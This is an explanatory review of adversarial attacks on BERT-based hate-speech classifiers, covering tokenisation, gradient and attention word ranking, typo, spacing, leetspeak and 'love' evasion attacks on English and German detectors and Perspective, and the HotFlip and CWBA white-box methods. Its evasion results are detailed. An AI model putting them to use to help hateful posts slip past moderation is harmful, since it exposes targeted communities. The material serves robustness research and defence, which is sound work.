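# White-box adversarial attacks on BERT hate-speech classifiers and the character-level defences against them

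## How BERT classifiers read text and how attacks on them are scored

A hate-speech classifier is a program that labels posts, usually as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms use them because users publish far more text than human moderators can check. Many classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. Small changes to a post's spelling or wording can reverse the label, even when the post's meaning stays the same to a human reader. Making such a change on purpose is an adversarial attack, and the altered post is an adversarial example.

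*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a successful attack. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ a post whose true label is $y$, and $x'$ the altered post. The attack succeeds if $F(x) = y$, $F(x') \neq y$, and people would take $x$ and $x'$ for the same message. The last condition is the hardest to check, because no formula can determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

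*White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) reports attacks on two German classifiers and compares two defences. One defence did better on the first dataset and the other on the second. Understanding this result requires knowing how BERT turns a post into a label and how researchers count a successful attack.

### Fine-tuning

BERT begins as a general model of text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage needs no human labels. The resulting network has 110 million parameters (340 million in the larger version). It turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version) that depends on the whole sentence around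 it.

Fine-tuning turns this network into a classifier. BERT puts an extra token at the front of every input, one that stands for no word, and the final vector at that position serves as a summary of the text. Call it $C$. The developer adds a single new matrix $W$ with one row per label, and the classifier's output is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

where the softmax turns the two raw scores into two probabilities that sum to 1. Training on labelled posts then minimises the loss $L = -\log p_y$, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The updates change $W$ and every one of BERT's own parameters as well. Devlin and colleagues put the cost at an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors for any task in their paper, which helps to explain why so many people have done it.

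For German, Chan, Schweter and Möller (2020), in *German's Next Language Model*, trained GBERT, the model that Khan and colleagues later fine-tuned. It learned from up to 163 gigabytes of text, most of it scraped from the web. The best of the smaller versions reached a macro F1 of 78.2 out of 100 at sorting German tweets into offensive and other. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of deserving posts that get one. Macro F1 averages it over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.)

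Facebook comments were harder to classify. In *FHAC at GermEval 2021*, Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski (2021) fine-tuned German models on comments from the page of a television talk show, one of the two datasets in the German attack study. They used a slightly deeper classification layer than the original recipe and averaged the outputs of up to 400 models. F1 for toxic comments still reached only about 0.72 on the test data, so a classifier for this task makes many mistakes even without an attack.

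Large language models can now classify hate speech from a written instruction, without fine-tuning, but Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, still call BERT-type models the standard backbone for supervised hate-speech classification. In the most recent comparison, *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol on English posts. When trained and tested on posts from the same dataset, DistilBERT scored a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82. It beat both commercial models on two of three datasets and lost to both on the third, where GPT-6 Sol reached 0.90.

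The supervised classifiers, however, lost up to 54 points on datasets other than their own. A DistilBERT trained on one set of social-media comments scored 0.27 on a set of purpose-written test cases, where GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98. Small models are still faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Sol took a median of 1.4 seconds per post and cost about $1.18 per thousand posts, and *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) argues that large models need too much computing power to be used where delay and cost matter. A fine-tuned BERT therefore remains a sensible choice for a platform with its own labelled data, at least in English.

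### Attention weights and gradients

An attacker with a limited number of edits wants to change the words that most affect the label. Two quantities inside the model help identify these words.

The first is the attention weight. In each layer, BERT recomputes every token's vector as a mixture of information from all the tokens in the post. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ contributes to the new vector of token $i$:

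$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes from the two tokens, and the weights for each $i$ sum to 1. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 such mechanisms in each, so a single post produces 144 tables of weights, which an attacker must combine into one score per word. *BERT Probe* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) describes the software used in the German experiments. The software starts with the highest-scoring word and works downwards. A high weight means that a token contributes heavily to the mixture, but it does not necessarily mean that the label would change without that token.

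The gradient is more directly related to the label. Token $j$ enters the network as a vector $e_j$. The gradient $\partial L / \partial e_j$ gives the direction in which a tiny change to that vector would raise the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The classifier's answer is therefore sensitive to words with large gradients. A typo replaces one vector with several others, which is not a tiny change, but the gradient is still a good guide to which words are vulnerable. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put one typo into each sentence of a sentiment test. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the largest gradient, but only to 91.7% when it was in the word with the smallest.

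### Subword tokens and the "moserator" example

BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 entries, some whole words and the rest fragments, so most words have no vector of their own. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits each post at spaces and then cuts each word into vocabulary entries. It finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts that off, and repeats the search on what is left. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

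This works well enough when words are spelled correctly. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show the English tokenizer splitting "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", whose vectors together come close to the meaning of the word. German words are split more often because of the language's long compounds. In danieldk.eu's *Transformer debugging* (2023), a German BERT tokenizer keeps "ist", "ein" and "und" whole but splits "Kneippkurort", a type of spa town, into four pieces.

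A typo disrupts the tokenizer's search for the longest match. Khan and colleagues show a German post in which their attack changed "moderator" to "moserator", replacing the "d" with "s", the key next to it. They do not list the resulting tokens, so the last two rows of this table only illustrate the mechanism. The other rows are real tokenizer output.

| Word | Pieces | Source |
|---|---|---|
| nature | nature | Kumar and colleagues, English BERT |
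| natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e | Kumar and colleagues, English BERT |
| Kneippkurort | Knei, ##pp, ##kur, ##ort | danieldk.eu, German BERT |
| moderator | moderator | illustration |
| moserator | mos, ##era, ##tor | illustration |

The tokenizer looks up "moserator", finds nothing, and drops letters from the right until "mos" matches. It then treats "erator" the same way and gets "##era", which leaves "##tor". These three tokens replace the familiar one. BERT learned their vectors from unrelated words, and a classifier trained on a few thousand posts is unlikely to have learned what the sequence means.

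The illustration probably overstates the typo's effect somewhat. GBERT distinguishes capitals from small letters and shares its vocabulary with an earlier German BERT, for which the tokenizer code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts language models, preserves capitals. German capitalises the noun "Moderator", but Khan and colleagues print the post in lower case. If the vocabulary lacks the lower-case form, the tokenizer already splits the correct spelling into pieces, so the typo has less effect.

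The position of a typo also matters. In *Adv-BERT*, "robustnesss", with an extra final "s", becomes "robust", "##ness", "##s", and most of the meaning survives because the tokenizer's search had already matched the front of the word. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to this kind of noise, since one altered character can split a word that used to be a single token.

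Subwords are still useful, because fragments of a misspelled word evidently give BERT more information than a generic "unknown" token. Kumar and colleagues tried splitting text only at spaces, which turns every unlisted word into that token. With 5% of characters altered, this lowered the score on a sentence-similarity task from 0.75 to 0.59, and on clean text it lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.69. They did not retrain BERT for the new scheme, which puts splitting at spaces at a disadvantage in this comparison.

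### What an attacker may know and change

A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its attention weights or gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or nothing from the model at all. Anyone can download GBERT, but a platform seldom publishes the classifier it fine-tunes from such a model, so an ordinary user trying to get a post past moderation is limited to black-box attacks. White-box tests are mostly useful to the classifier's owner, for estimating how much harm an attack could do in the worst case.

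Attacks also differ in the unit of text they change. A character-level attack inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters inside words. Examples include writing "moserator" for "moderator" and replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one of the same shape. A word-level attack replaces or inserts whole words. Other attacks rephrase entire sentences, but the comparison of spelling defences does not cover them.

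Without limits any attack would succeed, since replacing a threat with a cake recipe certainly changes the label. Researchers therefore impose constraints. One is a cap on the number of edits, often called the perturbation budget, which users of BERT Probe can set themselves. Another is similarity of meaning. Khan and colleagues turn the original and the altered post into one vector each, compute the cosine similarity

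$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and reject any altered post that scores below 0.9363, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They also require a replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original, so that a noun gives way to a noun.

These checks are weaker than they look, particularly for hate speech. In one example that Chai and colleagues collect, a word-level attack replaced a sexist slur with "knuckleheads" and changed the label from hate to non-hate. Both words are plural nouns and the rest of the sentence is the same, but a human moderator might well agree with the new label, in which case the classifier was right and the attack only made the post milder.

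Khan and colleagues apply the similarity and part-of-speech checks only to their word-level attack. They say the character-level attack makes a limited number of modifications, but they don't give the limit. The "moserator" post suggests it is high, since ten of the post's 23 words contain an error and two web links are also damaged. A German reader could still follow the post but would notice the changes.

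### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Take $N$ posts, of which the classifier labels $c$ correctly before the attack. The attack then changes the labels of $s$ of those $c$ posts. Two scores are in common use:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{s}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{c - s}{N}$$

The posts that the classifier had wrong from the start stay in the second score as errors. They drop out of the first, because an attacker has nothing to gain from them. Putting the two together gives

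$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

so neither score determines the other unless the clean accuracy is also known. Suppose that two models each face the same 100 posts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Labels changed by the attack | 45 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45% | 30% |

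The two models are equally robust by attack success rate, but after the attack A still classifies 1.5 times as many posts correctly as B. Success rate can also make models with the same accuracy under attack look different. If the attack had changed only 15 of B's labels, its success rate against B would be 25% and B would seem twice as robust as A, though both would end at 45% accuracy.

Published results can be converted in the same way. Chai and colleagues cite a character-level attack that used look-alike letters and invisible characters to cut an English classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, which works out to a success rate of about 86%. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Thirty changed labels are 50% of the 60 posts model B classified correctly, but 30% of all 100 posts. BERT Probe counts an example as adversarial when its predicted label flips, but neither that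 paper nor the German study specifies which denominator it uses.

### Evasion and false alarms

An attack can flip a label in two directions. It can make the classifier label a hateful post as harmless, which is called evasion, or label a harmless post as hateful, which is a false alarm. The formula above counts either flip as one success, though the two mean very different things to a moderator.

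Suppose 40 of the 100 posts are hateful, and model A correctly labels 35 of them and 55 of the 60 harmless ones. The attack flips 45 of these 90 correct labels, so its success rate is 50% regardless of how many flips are evasions and how many are false alarms. With 35 evasions and 10 false alarms, every hateful post gets through. With 5 evasions and 40 false alarms, the classifier still catches 30 of the 40 hateful posts but also flags 45 of the 60 harmless ones.

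Attackers have a plausible motive for evasion, since someone who writes a hateful post wants it to stay up. Hardly anyone misspells a harmless post to have it removed, so false alarms matter more as a sign of how ordinary typos could affect ordinary users. Paschalides and colleagues point to harm from both errors, since wrongly flagged posts can include counterspeech and people's references to their own identity, while missed hateful posts leave the targeted communities exposed. A platform cannot tell which of these problems it has from a success rate that pools the two directions, as the figures of Khan and colleagues do.

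### Explicit and implicit defences

An explicit defence repairs the text before it reaches the classifier, for instance by changing "moserator" back to "moderator". An implicit defence instead changes how the classifier is trained and leaves the text as it is. In Khan and colleagues' version, the developer attacks the classifier, gives the successful adversarial examples a third label, "abstain", and trains a new classifier on these and the normal posts, so that it can abstain when a text looks tampered with. "Implicit" here means that the protection is in the classifier, and is unrelated to "implicit hate speech", the usual name for hateful posts that avoid slurs and open insults.

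## Typos and spacing changes made without access to the model

A white-box attack takes more effort than a black-box one, and whether it is worth the effort depends on how much damage an attacker can do without access to the model. Two linked studies measured that damage, one on English detectors in 2018 and one on German systems in 2022. Their attacks apply the same rule to every post, such as swapping two letters in each longer word, and use nothing from inside the model.

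### Seven English detectors from before BERT

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers. None of them uses BERT, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the German study reused most of the attacks. Two of the detectors work on character n-grams (runs of one to five characters). The other five work on whole words, and a misspelled word usually did not appear in their training data.

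Before attacking the detectors, Gröndahl and colleagues checked how well they work on each other's data. The four two-class designs scored within 0.07 macro F1 of one another when trained and tested on the same dataset. No detector scored above 0.51 on a dataset other than its own, and the worst scored 0.11. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the training data matters more than the design of the model. Part of the drop probably comes from differences in how the datasets are labelled, since one covers personal attacks on Wikipedia and another covers racist and sexist tweets. The DistilBERT results of Paschalides and colleagues show that the problem persisted in later detectors.

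In training, one detector came to associate unknown words with harmless posts. This made it seem unusually good at recognising tweets that are offensive but not hateful. It passed 89% of them as harmless, while the other detectors passed 23% to 40%, but it did not know over 40% of the words in an average tweet from this test. Anyone who misspells enough words can exploit this association.

Gröndahl and colleagues then altered the hateful posts in each test set and left the harmless ones alone, so every drop in the next table comes from evasion. The typo attack swaps two letters inside a word but keeps the first and last in place, which makes the word easier to read. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits that look similar. The added-spaces attack splits each content word at a random point. The last column shows the effect of appending 10 to 50 common English words to the post. The scores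 are F1 for the hateful class.

| Detector and training data | Before | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Words appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, CNN+GRU, hateful tweets against all others | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
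| Words, CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Words, CNN+GRU, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Words, LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression, tweets in three classes | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

(CNN+GRU and LSTM are two kinds of neural network that were common before BERT.)

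Removing the spaces turns a whole post into one unknown word, so a word-based detector has no familiar words to use. Most runs of characters stay intact, so the character-based detectors lost only about 0.2. The detectors' training data also differed, which complicates the comparison. Both character-based detectors learned from Wikipedia comments, which are about four times as long as the tweets used to train all the word-based ones. This matters little for removed spaces, where the difference is large and its cause obvious, but it may matter a good deal for appended words, where one of the word-based detectors held up better than either character-based one.

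Gröndahl and colleagues also tried adversarial training, adding an altered copy of every training post. It worked best against leetspeak, which always changes a letter in the same way. The CNN+GRU detector for racist and sexist tweets recovered from a score of 0.09 to 0.77. The same detector recovered to 0.67 against typos and 0.66 against added spaces. These changes vary from one post to the next, and a word of $n$ letters can split in $n-1$ places, so the test posts still contain fragments that were not in the training posts. The score stayed at 0.00 against removed spaces, since a whole post written as one word is unlikely to occur twice. For the three-class detector, retraining against words taken from harmless posts lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.30. Even the good results somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because the same program altered both the training and test posts.

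Developers of character-based detectors can counter spacing attacks more simply, by stripping all spaces from the training and test text. This lowered scores by at most 0.03.

The attack in the title of Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019) removes the spaces and appends the word "love". It brought all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or below, as removing the spaces alone had already done. The extra word is there in case a model treats unknown text as hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the combination on Perspective, a service from Google's unit Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. Nine sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 fell to between 0.15 and 0.37. The researchers took this as a sign that Perspective was word-based, though Google had not published the model.

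### The attacks repeated in German

Wunderlin (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, adapted the experiment to German, partly with the original code. Wunderlin kept the typos, leetspeak, added spaces and removed spaces, but replaced the long lists of appended words with spaced-out letters ("w o r d") and with removed spaces followed by "Liebe" (German for "love"). This is a bachelor's thesis from the University of Zurich and should carry less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but it reports its data and problems in detail.

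The first system was Perspective. Wunderlin used its "identity attack" score, the closest match to hate speech, and counted a post as flagged if it scored above 0.65. That threshold came from trying several on the same test posts, which probably made Perspective's measured performance before the attack slightly higher.

The second was HateMonitors, which Saha, Mathew and colleagues (2019) built for the HASOC 2019 research competition. It came first in the German task of separating hateful or offensive posts from the rest. The system passes each post through a multilingual BERT and through LASER, a sentence encoder from Facebook. It joins the two vectors into one list of 1,792 numbers, and a set of decision trees assigns the label. BERT only supplies features, so HateMonitors differs from the fine-tuned classifiers in the German white-box study.

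Wunderlin tested both systems on 850 posts from each of three datasets. HASOC 2019 contains posts from Twitter and Facebook, DeTox contains tweets from early 2021, and RP-Crowd contains reader comments from the website of the newspaper *Rheinische Post*. Of the 2,550 posts, 213 were hateful, and 133 of those came from DeTox. The other two datasets had about 40 each, so a few posts can noticeably change the scores on those datasets.

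Before any attack, HateMonitors correctly labelled only one post as hateful, for an F1 of 0.009. Wunderlin traced part of this poor performance to LASER vectors that differed slightly from the ones Saha and colleagues had published, but never found out why they differed. To have something to measure, Wunderlin also counted HateMonitors' "offensive" labels as "hateful", and the table does the same. All scores are again F1 for the hateful class.

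| System and dataset | Before | Typos | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Removed + "Liebe" | Leetspeak | Spaced-out letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, HASOC 2019 | 0.216 | 0.152 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perspective, DeTox | 0.465 | 0.334 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perspective, RP-Crowd | 0.312 | 0.165 | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
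| Perspective, all | 0.344 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.165 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HateMonitors, HASOC 2019 | 0.171 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HateMonitors, DeTox | 0.317 | 0.262 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HateMonitors, RP-Crowd | 0.179 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HateMonitors, all | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

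Leetspeak and spaced-out letters were the most damaging, and neither system caught any hateful posts under either one. Perspective gave the same score, 0.070573, to 1,155 of the leetspeak posts and 1,655 of the spaced-out ones. Wunderlin suspects this is a default value for text the model cannot process.

Removed spaces come next in the thesis's ranking, but Perspective's low F1 on them came mainly from false alarms rather than evasion. More than 1,500 posts without spaces scored 0.702, just above the threshold, so Perspective flagged them even though most were harmless. Its F1 of 0.165 is hardly better than the 0.154 it would have got by flagging all 2,550 posts. With a threshold of 0.71, it would have passed those same posts as harmless. Adding "Liebe" had a similar effect. It lowered their score to 0.070573, which removed the false alarms but let the hateful posts among them through. This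 also explains why the extra word raised the F1 on RP-Crowd, where the false alarms had reduced Perspective's F1 more than the missed hateful posts later did.

Unlike Gröndahl and colleagues, Wunderlin altered harmless posts as well as hateful ones, so the two tables are not directly comparable. Every attack in the thesis also lowercased the text and deleted the punctuation. German capitalizes nouns, and without a test that changes only capitals and punctuation, nobody can tell how much of Perspective's loss came from these changes.

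### Perspective since these tests

Jigsaw changed Perspective between the two studies and again after the second. Wunderlin translated the nine sentences from 2018 into German and ran the "love" attack on both versions, this time on the toxicity score. In 2018 all nine English sentences had dropped below 0.40, the level under which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic, but in 2022 only one did. The average drop was 0.28 in English and 0.37 in German. Nine sentences are a very small sample, but the improvement in English is clear.

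In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a new classifier that reads the bytes of a text directly, so it has no fixed vocabulary that a typo could fall outside. When they replaced up to half the letters in English comments with look-alikes, all the models got worse, but the new one beat the existing Perspective and a BERT baseline at every level of damage. Further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced brought its AUC back up to 86.0. (AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.) The subword model mT5 reached 84.5 after the same training. Reading text below the word level therefore still helps, as it did in 2018, but by much less once both models have been trained on damaged text.

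Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. German was not among them, so Wunderlin's results concern the older system.

Neither version will be available after December 31, 2026, when Perspective closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, and it stopped taking new usage requests in February. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 research papers that used the service, including 83 on toxicity and hate-speech detection that mostly treated it as a system to evaluate. Once Perspective closes, no one will be able to rerun those tests, including the ones above.

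### Why spacing changes do more damage than typos

The F1 scores for HateMonitors fell further under added spaces than under typos, and the gap is clearer in the number of changed labels. Before any attack, HateMonitors flagged 454 posts and left 2,096 unflagged.

| Attack | Flagged posts that lost the flag | Unflagged posts that gained one |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 262 (58%) | 457 (22%) |
| Spaces added | 395 (87%) | 156 (7%) |
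| Spaces removed | 446 (98%) | 15 (under 1%) |

These counts include posts that HateMonitors had mislabelled before the changes, so they are not attack success rates. They do show that typos pushed labels in both directions, while spacing changes mostly made posts look harmless.

The likely reason is that BERT's tokenizer uses spaces to find words before splitting them into pieces. Changing the spaces therefore disrupts a step that all later steps depend on, while swapping two letters affects only one word.

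Without spaces, the harmless sentence "das ist gut" ("that is good") becomes "dasistgut", which a German tokenizer might split into "das", "##ist" and "##gut". "##ist" is the piece that ends words like "Pianist", and BERT learned a different vector for it than for the verb "ist". In a longer post, the tokenizer may also cut across the old word boundaries, because it always takes the longest match. Putting spaces between letters disrupts tokenization even more, because the tokenizer then finds no piece longer than one letter.

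Wunderlin believes a similar explanation applies to HateMonitors, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The two attacks also differ in how much they change, because the typo attack skips words of fewer than four letters while the spacing attack splits short words too. In the thesis's four-word example, the typo attack altered one word and the spacing attack three.

A single missing space harms a hate-speech classifier about as much as a typo, or slightly more. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short English test posts for hate-speech classifiers and tried them on two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. Their published examples of spelling changes alter only one word or one gap. The models recognised 70% and 59% of the hateful posts when two neighbouring letters were swapped, 68% and 51% when a space was missing, and 44% and 38% when letters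 were spaced out. Removing spaces does far more damage when an attacker removes all of them.

Large language models seem to handle such changes better. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that ChatGPT recognised between 84% and 100% of hateful posts with missing spaces, spaced-out letters or leetspeak, depending on the language. It also labelled as hateful most posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so some of that success may come from flagging almost anything.

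### What a white-box attack can still improve

Leetspeak in every word reduced the F1 of both German systems to zero. If the only goal is to get past the classifier, a white-box attack could at best do equally well.

Every reader notices leetspeak. It is also easy to undo, since a program can turn most of the digits back into letters, as Gröndahl and colleagues point out. A white-box attack would therefore have to achieve its effect with fewer or less visible changes.

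Wunderlin tested how many changes Perspective could withstand, using a single hateful post that scored 0.951. The score was 0.966 with leetspeak in two words, 0.609 with three words altered, and 0.331 with leetspeak throughout. Altering three words was therefore enough to get below the threshold of 0.65, although the thesis concludes that only the heaviest version did. Wunderlin picked the words by guessing which ones mattered. Gradients and attention weights could provide a measurement instead, and the sentiment test in *Adv-BERT* suggests that the choice of word matters a great deal.

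## Using gradients and attention to choose what to change

An attacker who wants to alter as little of a post as possible must decide which words to change and what to change them to. Gradients can help with both decisions, but attention weights can help only with the first.

### Estimating the effect of a character swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known gradient attack on text, which targets a classifier that reads one character at a time. The classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character in the text is 1 and all the others are 0.

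Write $x_i^{(c)}$ for the entry that belongs to symbol $c$ at position $i$. Swapping the character $a$ for $b$ at that position changes just two numbers: $x_i^{(a)}$ drops from 1 to 0, and $x_i^{(b)}$ rises from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, the loss $L$ changes by the gradient times the change in the input, summed over all entries. Only two entries have changed, so

$$L(x') - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

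The attacker picks the position and new character that make this difference largest. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give every entry of the gradient, and the attacker then finds each difference by subtraction. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible swaps, so measuring them all exactly would take 13,800 forward passes.

A toy classifier shows how good the estimate is. It has two labels and adds up one weight per character to get a score $z$ for the correct label. Its loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. Suppose the text contains "mood", where the "m" has a weight of 0.2 and the "d" has 1.0, and the weights of all the other characters add up to −0.2. Then $z = 1$, the correct label has a probability of 73%, and each gradient entry is −0.27 times the weight of its character.

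| Swap | Weight, old to new | New entry minus old entry | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d to P | 1.0 to −1.0 | 0.27 − (−0.27) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 27% |
| d to x | 1.0 to 0.4 | −0.11 − (−0.27) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 60% |
| m to v | 0.2 to 1.2 | −0.32 − (−0.05) | −0.27 | −0.19 | 88% |

The estimate ranks the swaps correctly and identifies the only one that flips the label, but it gives barely half of that swap's true effect. A gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and going from 0 to 1 is a large one. The ranking must be right here because the toy model only adds weights. In a neural network, a character's effect depends on its neighbours, so the ranking can also be wrong.

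To make several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search, recomputing the gradient after each change and keeping the ten most promising sets of changes at every step. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of character swaps, because every later character in the word shifts by one place.

### Results on a character-level classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network that sorts English news stories into four topics. In one story about a township's hundredth birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

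Using swaps alone, HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of the test texts. In a separate run that also allowed insertions and deletions, Ebrahimi and colleagues capped the changes at 10% of a text's characters. The attack changed 4.18% on average, or about eight characters in a text of 200. It still succeeded on more than 90% of texts when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. A black-box attack that tried random character changes did considerably worse. Random changes are a weak baseline, however, so this result is little evidence of how HotFlip would compare with a black-box attack that carefully selects which words to change.

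The changes barely changed the meaning for human readers. Crowd workers sorted the original stories with a median accuracy of 87.49% and the altered ones with 85.71%. HotFlip also forbids swaps that produce another word in the vocabulary, such as changing "mood" to "food".

Whole words were much harder to swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the same formula to a word-level sentiment classifier and required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They found only 41 adversarial examples by changing one or two words, 2% of the texts the classifier had labelled correctly.

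### Why the method does not carry over to BERT

BERT takes subword tokens as input and has no separate entry for each character, so the derivative $\partial L / \partial x_i^{(b)}$ does not exist for a letter.

A typo can also change the number of tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give the example of "boston", which BERT's tokenizer keeps whole, and "bosfon", which it splits into "bo", "##sf" and "##on". Every later token then moves two places to the right. HotFlip's formula doesn't cover this kind of change because it compares two symbols at one fixed position.

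The formula works for swapping one token for another, but the result seldom looks like a typo. Afriat (2023), in *Are BERT-based fact-checking models robust against adversarial attack?*, tried this on a BERT fact-checker, with up to 20 swaps per text. The attack succeeded only about 30% of the time and often inserted words such as "archived" or "buenos". The success rate deserves little weight because this is a bachelor's thesis whose author doubts the results, but the replacements still illustrate the problem.

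### Replacing the middle of a word

Liu and colleagues' attack, CWBA, works around the missing gradient by treating a typo as the replacement of a word piece. The attack has three steps.

The attack first ranks words by the length of their gradients, averaged over each word's subword tokens. This works on BERT because the embeddings of the existing tokens have gradients.

Next it splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if BERT would normally keep the word whole. It leaves the first and last pieces unchanged. In a simplified version of the "boston" example, the pieces might be "bo", "##st" and "##on", and the attack would look for a replacement for "##st".

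The third step searches for that replacement. CWBA gives every piece $j$ in the vocabulary a weight $\pi_j$ and feeds BERT the blend

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j \, e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the vector of piece $j$. The weights can change smoothly, so they have gradients. Gradient descent shifts them towards pieces that make the classifier wrong, while two penalties favour pieces that look like the original and have the same length. (Some random noise in the weights, a technique known as Gumbel-softmax, helps the search settle on a single piece.) The attack then puts the winning piece back into the word.

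The tokenizer may split the new word differently from how the attack assembled it. Liu and colleagues report that this happened to 31.2% of the altered words but caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

On news stories, CWBA, which uses gradients to choose the words to change, cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% (a 97% attack success rate). When Liu and colleagues chose the words at random and left the rest of the attack unchanged, accuracy fell only to 54.2% (a 43% success rate). The random version did worse even though it changed more characters, so the choice of words matters a great deal in this attack.

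CWBA's altered texts are harder to read than HotFlip's. People labelled 90.3% of the original news stories correctly but only 80.8% of the attacked ones, so some of the successful attacks probably changed what readers understood.

Liu and colleagues also report that CWBA needs 6.1 queries per text, against 319 for DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that misspells important words. The 6.1 apparently leaves out the search itself, which runs up to 300 rounds of gradient descent per attempt. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) reran CWBA on a BERT news classifier in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. It took 174 seconds per text and succeeded 86.7% of the time. Their own attack, Charmer, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded 98.5% of the time and took under nine seconds per text.

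### Ranking words by attention

Attention weights take less computation to obtain than gradients, since the classifier already computes them whenever it processes a text. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested whether these weights reveal where a classifier is vulnerable. Their attack replaces one word per text. It averages the attention weights over the 12 attention heads in BERT's first layer, picks the word with the highest or lowest score, and tries random replacements until the predicted label changes.

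Leave-one-out, used for comparison, ranks words by blanking out each one in turn and measuring how far the probability of the label moves. The attack then tries replacements for the word with the largest effect.

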